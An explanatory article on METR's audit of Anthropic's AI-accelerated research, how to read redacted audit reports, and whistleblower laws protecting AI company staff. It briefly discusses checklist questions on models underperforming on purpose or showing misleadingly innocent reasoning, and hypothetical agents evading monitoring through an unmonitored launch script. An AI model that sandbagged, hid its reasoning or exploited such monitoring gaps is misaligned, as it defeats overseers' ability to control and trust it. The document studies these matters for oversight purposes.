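METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how far AI itself was responsible. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on this from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

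The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

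Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. It is much less clear whether the result applies to messier work.

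METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models wasn't the explanation, but thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". That is plausible, since METR had seen forecasts for a future model and the computing power used in each area of training. But almost any precise account of how Anthropic improves its models would help a competitor, so this reason could justify removing nearly all the useful detail.

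It is hard to guess which way a company would want to slant such a report. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. News that its models were improving twice as fast could attract investors as well as alarm legislators.

METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. For each conclusion, readers can check whether any public evidence supports it or whether it depends on withheld material. METR also stated that the table or another part of the report describes every redaction that was important for its conclusions. That statement is at least as useful as the table, because readers who trust METR don't have to wonder whether an unmentioned document would reverse the result.

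The table can't show how strong the withheld evidence is. METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Some redactions were also hard to describe without revealing what was removed, so the right to disclose limits is weakest in those cases.

Including results from unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could see one big jump, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. The internal results make that reading untenable. Under the terms of Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, an evaluator couldn't have published the unreleased models' results.

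METR's access also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. It was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was slightly below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

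The public sentence wasn't false, so outsiders couldn't have refuted it. But the difference matters when a company uses such a figure to judge whether its models have reached an early warning threshold. METR thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed that threshold.

### A dispute that the public evidence can't settle

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share of the speed-up is below 50%. The argument starts from a model in which progress depends on both research labour and the computing power that researchers use for experiments:

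progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles effective labour and the company adds no computing power, progress becomes only about 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55), because there aren't enough machines to test the extra ideas. If computing power for experiments also doubles, progress becomes twice as fast. Tadepalli thinks a company with more productive researchers would have a strong incentive to buy that extra computing power, and that METR's 80% credits AI with some of the computing power's effect. According to Tadepalli, the result doesn't depend on this exact equation.

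Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought more machines because AI had made its researchers more productive, one could credit AI with the whole increase. Tadepalli's way of counting is more useful for regulation, because it implies that limits on computing power for research would slow progress considerably. To choose between the estimates, outsiders would need to know how Anthropic's computing power for experiments had grown, but Anthropic keeps that secret. METR saw internal figures on computing power, but outsiders can't check whether it interpreted them correctly.

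Redaction keeps readers from checking the auditor's judgement, which is a serious drawback even if the auditor is honest and the company has good reasons for every cut. Investors accept a financial auditor's signed opinion without seeing the ledgers, partly because accountants broadly agree on how to check them. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the study of how humans might lose control of AI has no such settled methods, and that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Cotra works for METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

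### Judging a redaction

Readers can't tell whether a company was right to remove a passage they haven't seen, but an auditor who has read it can give an opinion. In both of its reviews of Anthropic's reports on sabotage by AI models, METR applied four criteria:

1. **Scope:** how much the company removed, and what kind of information it was.
2. **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons the company gave in public.
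3. **Balance:** whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
4. **Materiality:** whether the removed text mattered to any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

The March 2026 report had five redactions. Anthropic labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of the four contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic labelled the fifth "public safety", and METR thought the label should also have included operational security. METR considered all five redactions reasonable overall, but thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. The redacted text did not much influence METR's conclusions.

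In November, by contrast, the withheld evidence was central to the conclusions, so METR's mild verdict on the March redactions doesn't apply to the later report. The criteria also cover only text that a company wrote and then removed, so a company could avoid redactions by leaving sensitive evidence out of the first draft. In March, METR didn't review whether Anthropic should have included other information that it had shared only in private correspondence.

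Some of that correspondence persuaded METR to drop or downgrade objections. METR labelled several of these issues as resolved by private correspondence, so readers can see where it changed its mind because of messages they can't read.

A company can often replace confidential information in a report with a description of it. In 2025, METR recommended that Anthropic summarise redacted information about how much its models differed from earlier ones. The final report stated that METR had received an estimate of the increase in computing power, but did not include the estimate. For an earlier report on an OpenAI model, Sato, who works at METR, listed the missing material, which included longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details about a questionnaire. Sato said that none of the cuts had affected METR's conclusions or tone.

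### The assurance checklist

The questionnaire was an assurance checklist, which METR had used with OpenAI for GPT-5 and then adapted for Anthropic. It lists assumptions that an evaluator would otherwise have to make silently, and asks the company to confirm or deny each one with a brief explanation. METR asked Anthropic to confirm, among other things, that:

- nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce an ability relevant to Anthropic's risk thresholds;
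- the model had no surprising features, unknown to METR, that would substantially change how dangerous it could be;
- Anthropic knew of no reason why the chain of thought would look misleadingly innocent;
- monitoring that should have caught the model doing badly on purpose had found no such behaviour at any point in training;
- Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging the upper limit of the model's dangerous autonomous abilities.

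The last item is valuable because auditors can't ask about something they don't know exists. If a company confirms it and an important fact comes out later, the company has made a false statement rather than just failed to mention something.

METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It then arranged private interviews with employees who hadn't seen the answers. It had completed only one by the time of publication, and that interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies. One employee was unlikely to know enough to check every answer, so the interview mostly tested the method and did little to verify the answers.

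Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest. A company can be wrong about its own training, so an attestation is much stronger if somebody has to look up the evidence before signing it.

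METR published the questions but couldn't publish Anthropic's answers, so readers know that Anthropic completed the checklist but not which assumptions it confirmed. A company willing to sign such answers could usually let the auditor publish at least "confirmed" or "not confirmed" beside each question, with sensitive explanations removed.

### How to read a redacted report

It helps to assess each conclusion separately, because a single report can contain some that readers can check and others they have to take on trust, as METR's work at Anthropic does.

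| Conclusion | What readers can examine | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks | Growth in the index, its uncertainty, and the lower results from other methods | Anthropic's internal scores, and METR's reading of the withheld evidence |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | General models of research, one of which gives a lower share | METR's judgement of confidential data |
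| No obvious bottleneck will stop further acceleration in the next year | Very little, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes | Nearly the whole argument |
| Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by July | The wording of the public report, and what METR disclosed about the private one | The figures behind METR's calculation |

The public evidence alone supports the claim that progress has sped up fairly well, but the figure of two less well. A reader who distrusts METR could accept the first claim and suspend judgement on the last three. Even readers who trust it should give the conclusion about bottlenecks less weight, because no outside expert has been able to check it for mistakes.

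How much readers trust an auditor should depend on things they can check, such as its conflicts of interest, the access it had and whether it chose its own samples. A record of publishing unwelcome conclusions also helps. METR has such a record at Anthropic, and the May review is the clearest example.

The meaning of an unexplained gap in an audit report depends on the auditor's contract. If the auditor had the right to disclose limits and stated that no redaction affected its conclusions, a missing paragraph is probably harmless. If the auditor had no such right, readers can't infer anything from its silence, because the report would look the same whether the company had removed a password or a serious warning. Readers should therefore check the terms of the agreement before the findings and, if the report doesn't give them, assume that the auditor may have been unable to object.

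Readers can't always tell when a report leaves something out. An auditor may announce that it will examine five questions and publish answers to only four, which readers will notice only if they compare the report with the original plan. A company may also leave evidence out of its own document from the start. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes a non-public supplement from Anthropic that contained some results of its internal monitoring and the questions from its staff survey. A report with no redactions may therefore still depend on evidence that the public hasn't seen.

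When a redaction removes the evidence for a claim, it is sensible for readers to go back to what they believed about the claim before the audit. The gap isn't evidence that the company is hiding something terrible, since a careful company and a guilty one may redact the same page. Suppose a report concludes that a company monitors its AI agents adequately, but omits the share of agents covered. If the auditor explains that it listed every way of starting an agent and compared the list with the monitoring records, readers still learn something. To redact that method too, the company would have to explain why it was secret. If the report contains neither the number nor the method, readers have only the company's claim and the auditor's word for it.

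## Which insiders the law protects

When redactions leave readers with only a company's claim and an auditor's word for it, the company's staff may be able to supply the rest, like the engineer who starts agents from a script that the monitor doesn't cover. But most American employers can dismiss people for almost any reason, so the engineer is safe only if a specific law forbids the company to punish that report. Four questions decide whether one does:

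1. Who is speaking? Every whistleblower law covers some employees, but many leave out contractors, former staff or people outside a particular team.
2. What is the report about? Many laws cover only illegal conduct, so a warning about a danger that breaks no law gets no protection.
3. Who receives it? A report to a regulator usually qualifies, and an interview with a newspaper usually doesn't.
4. What does the speaker believe, and on what grounds? Most laws ask for a reasonable belief, so someone who turns out to be wrong can still have protection.

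A report has to pass all four tests, so a researcher with excellent evidence of a real danger can still go unprotected if they send it to the wrong person.

The table compares the main laws on the first three questions. All of them accept a reasonable belief.

| Law | Who | About what | To whom | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | In force |
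| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | All employees | Breaches of any law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | In force |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees and many contractors, current and former | Breaches of law; danger to public health or safety | Managers, public bodies | In force |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors, current and former | Breaches of federal law involving AI; weak security; failure to deal with a danger | Regulators, police, Congress, managers, others at the company who can act | Bill |
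| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, suppliers and others | Breaches of EU law | The company, public authorities, sometimes the public | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Workers | Breaches of law; danger to anyone's health or safety | The employer, listed regulators, others under stricter conditions | In force |

### SB 53, clause by clause

California's SB 53 added a chapter of whistleblower rules to the state's Labor Code. A frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for making certain reports, or use any policy or contract to prevent those reports. Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, injury caused by losing control of a model, and theft of model weights that leads to injury or lost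 property.

Nobody knows yet how many people this covers. The Institute for Law & AI's legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, points out that anyone in information security arguably helps to prevent the theft of model weights, so a broad reading could cover a large share of the staff. A narrow reading might cover only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. The courts may eventually settle the question, but too late for someone who has to decide this week whether to report.

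Covered employees can report a breach of SB 53, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The second category is smaller than it sounds. Besides passing the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from one incident, the danger has to involve a model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
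- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A model that gave dangerous medical advice to a million people would not qualify, because the advice isn't on the list and the deaths wouldn't come from one incident. A huge cyberattack that a person directed wouldn't qualify under the second item either. The Institute also notes that, under a literal reading of the law, a risk of 49 deaths is too small to report. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger is big enough, but few people could estimate the death toll of a new kind of failure, and a cautious employee may keep quiet.

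The chapter is broader than the rest of SB 53 in one respect, because it covers danger from any of the developer's general-purpose models, including those below the computing threshold.

The employee can tell the state attorney general (there is a hotline), a federal authority, anyone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The law does not define "federal authority", and the Institute warns that it may not include members of Congress. The list omits journalists, auditors, and California's Office of Emergency Services, even though companies send their own incident reports to that office.

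The attorney general may pass a report on to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The clause doesn't mention the risk to the employee. SB 53 does exempt these reports from public-records requests, and from 2027 the attorney general must publish a yearly summary that protects employees' confidentiality. The Institute is more worried that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, so a fully protected report could still have no effect.

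Large frontier developers must also set up an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must give monthly updates to the person who made the report. Every quarter, it must show the reports and its responses to its officers and directors, except any accused in a report.

An employee may use the channel in good faith, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause, which is harder to show. Someone with an honest hunch could therefore use the channel as intended and have no claim under this chapter if the company identified and dismissed them. Nothing explicitly forbids a company from trying to identify them, which is easier when fewer people can use the channel.

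Developers must tell covered employees about these rights, either through notices at work, with an equivalent for new and remote staff, or through a yearly written notice that every covered employee acknowledges. A company that sends individual notices has to decide whom it considers covered, so a notice addressed to a particular employee would be useful evidence of coverage in a later dispute. An employee who never received one may still be covered.

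A company accused of retaliation will usually blame poor performance or a reorganisation. Under SB 53, the employee has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by the much higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the report. If a researcher reports a danger in March and loses their job in a reorganisation in April, a February list of job cuts that includes them would greatly help the company's case.

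Courts can award legal fees and order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. To get that order, the employee needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other staff. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. The employee's lawsuit is a more serious threat to the company than the state's fine for retaliation, which is at most $10,000, or 0.002% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer.

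SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. Staff on military projects should check for such a conflict before relying on the law.

### Does SB 53 cover too few people?

Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, still protects employees whom SB 53 leaves out. It covers any employee who reports a suspected breach of any law to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. SB 53 made this older law much more useful by making some bad safety practices illegal. Under section 1102.5, any employee can now report a large developer for ignoring its own published framework, making a materially false statement about following it, or failing to report a critical safety incident.

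Whether the law protects the engineer with the unmonitored script may therefore depend on how the company worded its framework. If the company promised to monitor every internal agent, the script is evidence of a breach, and section 1102.5 protects a report to the state. If it promised only "appropriate monitoring", the engineer may have only a danger to report, and only covered employees are protected when they report a danger to the state.

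The Institute for Law & AI criticises the law mainly for the people it leaves out. Frontier developers often use contractors to evaluate their models and attack them in tests, but neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 extends to contractors. Outside evaluation providers have no protection if they make reports or help a government investigation. The law also omits family members, whom the EU's rules include. In many couples in the San Francisco area, both partners work in AI, so one could lose a job because of the other's report.

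The Institute does see an advantage in a narrow rule, because the people who handle these risks every day are probably the best placed to judge them. Californian officials don't yet have much expertise in frontier AI, and under a broader rule they could receive so many reports from people who had misunderstood an experiment that they would miss the few that mattered. Each report might also give trade secrets to another office that could leak them.

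These are reasons to filter reports, and SB 53 already does that by requiring reasonable cause and a very serious danger. Also limiting who may speak mostly excludes people who have strong evidence but whose jobs don't qualify. It also excludes those with the fewest other ways to raise the problem, since a safety researcher at least has an official duty to do so.

### New York's broader law

New York's section 740 protects far more people, though it doesn't mention AI. JD Supra's *Q. As a New York employer, what do I need to know* explains that the law covers former employees and independent contractors, and that a reasonable belief is enough even if the employer broke no law. Another JD Supra article says the contractors must do work that furthers the employer's business.

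Section 740 also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It sets no minimum number of deaths, and the Institute for Law & AI says significant harm to one person can be enough. A contractor in New York who reasonably believes that a model will help somebody poison a neighbour can report this with protection. In California, even the company's most senior safety researcher might have no protection for the same report unless the company had also broken a law.

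Workers who win can get punitive damages and compensation for future lost pay, according to Hogan Lovells' *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments*. Workers have two years to sue and can ask for a jury. But they generally have to make a good-faith effort to tell a manager before they go to a public body. Exceptions include imminent and serious danger and a reasonable fear that the employer would destroy evidence.

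Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* described a 2025 version of the act that would have added AI-specific rules, including workplace notices and court orders against retaliation. The final act appears to leave whistleblower protection to section 740, the general law. The omission probably matters little, because section 740 already covers contractors and reports of dangers that don't violate any law.

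### The gap in federal law

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the United States has no single whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a substantial and specific danger, but only from government employees. Private-sector laws mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and usually don't cover a warning about an AI model.

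They give the example of an OpenAI employee who foresaw July's attack on Hugging Face and warned a government body. It is unclear whether any current law would have protected that person. SB 53 would have applied only if the employee was in the covered group and had reason to expect far worse damage than the attack caused, or if OpenAI had also broken the law.

Employees of federal contractors are a partial exception, because they can report a substantial and specific danger to Congress, an inspector general and a few other bodies. Many large AI companies have federal contracts, but how closely the danger has to relate to the contract is unsettled. The law also has a gap when a government official orders the contractor to punish someone. congress.wiki (2026) records that the Senate took up a bill on this in May, and Newsroom America reported that it was on the House floor schedule for 30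 November.

The main proposal for AI staff is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with five colleagues from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report any of the following:

- a security weakness that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology;
- a breach of federal law in developing, deploying or using AI;
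- a "failure to appropriately respond to" a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security.

The last item closes most of the gap, but it covers reports about the company's failure to respond to a danger, not reports about the danger itself. A researcher who calls a regulator the day after discovering a danger might have to explain what response the company had already failed to give. Someone who had raised the problem with a manager and received no answer would have a much stronger case.

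The U.S. Senate text lists any member of Congress as a recipient of protected reports. Successful whistleblowers would get their jobs back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. Whistleblowers would first complain to the Labor Department and could go to court if it hadn't decided within 180 days. The bill allows up to six years for some lawsuits, but the first complaint would follow an aviation law's procedure, which normally sets a 90-day deadline. An employee who spent four months negotiating severance before complaining could therefore lose the claim.

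Sayidali and colleagues consider the AI Whistleblower Protection Act the strongest proposal so far. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee responsible for the bill, but PolicySoup's bill tracker, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed it in committee in the summer of 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Congress was still working on that bill in early December.

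Two other proposals overlap with it. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, has its own whistleblower rules. In October, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, announced a bill for people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction. The commission polices deceptive business practices, so the bill might cover people who disclose false public claims about safety.

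### What a confidentiality agreement can't forbid

Almost everyone who works on unreleased models has signed a confidentiality agreement. In general, such an agreement can't stop a report that a whistleblower law protects. SB 53 bans contracts that would prevent covered employees from making protected reports, and the federal bill would void any waiver of the rights it creates, including an agreement to go to private arbitration first.

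The US securities rules reach much further. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) bars anyone from hindering a person from telling the commission about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule isn't limited to employees, and the SEC has applied it to private companies. Whistleblowers can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected when penalties exceed $1 million, and a company can't make them waive that award.

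A safety claim can become a securities matter if the company makes it to investors. Suppose a developer raises money by telling investors that it monitors all its agents, knowing this is false. An engineer could report that to the SEC whatever their contract says. The engineer couldn't rely on the rule to report a danger that the company had described honestly.

Protection against dismissal is narrower than the rule on agreements. The Dodd–Frank Act protects people only after they have reported to the SEC. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act also covers reports to managers, but mainly at companies with publicly traded shares. Staff at a private developer may therefore have to report to the SEC before either law protects them.

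Companies can also threaten to sue over trade secrets. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity from such claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity again does not cover reporting a danger that involves no suspected violation.

These protections don't give staff a general right to talk to the public. Some companies ask departing employees to promise never to criticise them, and a company may well be able to enforce that promise against someone who gives a newspaper interview, even if it can't enforce it against someone who reports to the SEC.

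### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a guide to the AI Act, the directive covers employees, part-time workers, contractors and suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report, and organisations connected to the whistleblower through work.

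Protection for reports about the AI Act began on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives new dates of December 2027 and August 2028 for duties on high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring. The delay doesn't appear to affect the whistleblowing date, but companies can't yet breach the postponed duties, so there is less to report about those systems. Duties on general-purpose models already apply. Some countries may be slow to update their own laws, so a whistleblower should check the law in their own country.

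The directive doesn't protect warnings about danger as such. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that ignores a serious danger will often be breaching the Act. The gap in protection is therefore much smaller than in the United States.

People can report to the company or go straight to a public authority. They can go to the press if they have already reported to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe that the public faces an imminent or obvious danger. Once a whistleblower shows that they reported and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it had other reasons for the action that caused the harm.

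The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, runs its own whistleblowing channel. According to the law firm Kinstellar, people can use a secure inbox to send reports and documents anonymously in any EU language, and officials can ask follow-up questions there. An employee in San Francisco could presumably use it, but SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators as recipients, and the AI Office can't make a California court reinstate a fired employee.

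The UK's Employment Rights Act has protected whistleblowers since 1999. It covers "workers", including many agency staff and some contractors, but not people who are genuinely in business for themselves. Workers can report a danger to someone's health or safety, even if no one is breaking the law, as long as they reasonably believe the report is in the public interest. A contract can't take this right away, and a tribunal can award unlimited compensation for an unfair dismissal.

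Workers can report a concern to their employer, or to a regulator on an official list if the matter falls within that regulator's remit. The list developed around fields such as finance, data protection and workplace safety, so someone worried about a scheming model may struggle to find a regulator that covers it. The conditions for going to the press are stricter. The worker must act reasonably and not for personal gain, and must usually have already raised the problem or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up.

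### Speaking to an auditor

None of these laws clearly protects an employee who tells the company's auditor about a danger. SB 53 and section 1102.5 protect reports to managers and certain fellow employees, and an auditor is neither. New York's law protects reports to managers and public bodies. The proposed FRONTIER Act would let auditors question staff, but such a law protects people who answer candidly only if it also forbids the company to punish them.

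The federal whistleblower bill comes closer to protecting reports to outside auditors. It would protect a report to another person "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate the misconduct. A paid auditor might fit that description, although an auditor who values independence would dislike being described that way. An unpaid evaluator would be less likely to fit it.

British law treats a report to an outsider as a report to the employer if it was made through a procedure the employer authorised. The EU's whistleblowing directive likewise lets a company have an outside party run its internal reporting channel.

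American companies could give employees much the same protection for talking to an auditor by appointing the auditor to receive reports under SB 53's anonymous channel. Without that appointment, an employee's report to a manager may be protected, but the company could still try to punish the employee for telling the auditor the same thing. OpenAI has approved some staff to talk with Apollo, but this permission is weaker than legal protection because the company might later say that someone had gone beyond the approved subject.

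### Four cases

Suppose four people at a large frontier developer in California each find evidence that its AI agents can evade monitoring. The table shows how California law treats each of them.

| Person | Telling a regulator | Telling a journalist | Telling the company's auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Yes, for a catastrophic danger or a breach of law | No clear protection | No clear protection |
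| Contractor | Only if the law treats them as an employee | No clear protection | No clear protection |
| Engineer outside the safety team | Yes, for a breach of law; probably not for danger alone | No clear protection | No clear protection |
| Embedded evaluator | Perhaps against their own employer, for a breach of law; not against the developer | No clear protection | Only what the contracts allow |

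**The safety researcher** thinks the agents could carry out a cyberattack that costs billions. The researcher's job is to assess such risks, so SB 53 protects a report to the attorney general even if the company has broken no law. If the likely damage were $200 million, that protection would not apply. In the EU, a researcher who reasonably believed that an attack was imminent and involved a breach of the AI Act could also go to a journalist.

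**The contractor** tests models for six months under a freelance agreement. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that a long-term, full-time contractor could argue in court for employee status. California's labour law supports this argument because it generally presumes that a paid worker is an employee unless the company shows, among other things, that the work lies outside its usual business. An AI company would struggle to show that about testing AI models, though the presumption has many exceptions. In New York, the contractor could normally report the danger to a public body after trying to raise it with a manager. The federal bill would also cover the contractor for reporting to a regulator or Congress, but not to the press.

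**The engineer** builds billing software and noticed the problem by accident. Section 1102.5 protects a report to the state if the engineer reasonably believes the company has broken its published framework or made a false statement about it. Quoting the relevant sentence of the framework in the report would help. If the engineer worked in the London office, the danger to people's safety could be enough for protection. Telling an auditor would then count as telling the employer if the company had authorised staff to report that way.

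**The embedded evaluator** works for a nonprofit that takes no fee from the developer. Section 1102.5 might stop the nonprofit from dismissing the evaluator for reporting a breach. The developer isn't the evaluator's employer, so it could still end the evaluator's access or sue over the confidentiality agreement. The federal bill probably wouldn't change this, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the person for work. The evaluator could report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services through California's public mechanism, but SB 53 doesn't protect members of the public from retaliation for doing so.

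Federal rules would still protect the evaluator's right to report a possible breach of securities law to the SEC, and would bar a trade-secrets claim against the evaluator for confidentially reporting illegal conduct to the government. In the EU, the evaluator could probably count as someone who works for a supplier, and the developer could be retaliating illegally if it cancelled the nonprofit's contract in revenge.

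Whether an evaluator may share a safety concern with another of the company's auditors, such as an accounting firm that checks its paperwork, depends only on their contracts. Before they start, evaluators can ask for a clause that lets them share such concerns with the company's other auditors, its board and any government body, and that bars the company from suing them or ending their access for doing so.

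## Reporting a safety concern from inside an AI company

Unlike an evaluator, an employee who discovers a danger can't negotiate terms in advance, but they can usually choose the order in which they act. Seeing a lawyer before writing to a manager delays the report by a few days, but an employee who writes first may find that their only record of the concern is vague, angry or addressed to someone no whistleblower law mentions. This section offers general information, not legal advice, because the right choice depends on where a person works and what they have signed.

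### Before telling anyone

It helps to write the concern down in two or three sentences and separate what the employee saw from what they suspect. For example, an engineer who starts agents from an unmonitored script knows that an agent ran on a certain day and that the monitor has no record of it, but is only guessing that half the department uses the same script. If the engineer presents both as facts and the guess is wrong, the company can easily dismiss the whole report. The engineer should also check what the company has promised about monitoring in its framework, because the wording may determine whether the law protects the report.

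The engineer could casually ask the team that runs the monitor, which might settle the matter in five minutes, because a second system may be recording those agents. A worrying answer would also be evidence that the company knew about the gap. But asking reveals who noticed it, so an engineer who might want to stay anonymous should decide about anonymity first.

Dated notes of what happened, who heard about it and what they replied are useful and usually safe, if they leave out confidential details. Copying files is much riskier, because an employee who forwards internal documents to a personal account gives the company a separate reason to fire them, and AI companies watch for such transfers because they fear theft. Courts sometimes excuse copying by a whistleblower, depending partly on how much the person took and whether they needed it. Noting a document's title and location is safer,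 and lets a regulator know what to demand. Employees can usually keep their own contract, equity papers and performance reviews. A good review from the month before a report would help if the company later blamed poor performance.

California generally forbids recording a confidential conversation unless everyone in it agrees, while New York requires only one participant's consent. An employer can usually read what staff write on its laptops and chat systems, so asking the company's own AI model how to report the company would be particularly unwise.

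The company's lawyers represent the company, however sympathetic they are. An independent lawyer can explain which laws apply, when the deadlines fall and which parts of a confidentiality agreement the company can't enforce. The employee should also ask how losing the job would affect their shares and visa. Employees usually forfeit unvested shares, which they have not yet fully earned, when their job ends. A worker on an H-1B visa, which is common among technology staff in the United States, generally has at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country.

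### Choosing whom to tell

Colleagues and managers can fix many problems faster than anyone else. Connecting the engineer's script to the monitor might take an afternoon, while a regulator could need months to understand why it mattered. But a report to them may reach the people responsible for the problem, who would then know who reported it and could delay fixing it.

Even a detailed proposal sent to the right person may not change a company's decision. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told the New York City Council in October 2026 about trying to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon. Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, reports that Turner sent Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures. According to Turner, Google signed the deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing the proposal.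 An employee in a similar position could set a deadline for a reply and decide in advance what to do if none comes.

A regulator can demand documents, and a report to one usually carries the strongest legal protection. But the regulator may lack technical staff, or have no power to act on conduct that is dangerous but legal. A report that names the systems and dates involved helps officials begin an investigation.

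Members of Congress can act even if no one has broken a law. They can write to the company, hold hearings and, through committees, issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or produce documents. As politicians, they may want publicity sooner than the employee does. California's AI law may not protect reports made to them, so a safety researcher there might report to the state attorney general first.

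Local politicians have become another option. New York's whistleblower law lets workers report to elected local bodies. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) describes a bill from the council's speaker, Julie Menin, that would give whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay after a report. A reward could offset a lost salary, but it wouldn't help someone who reports a danger that carries no fine.

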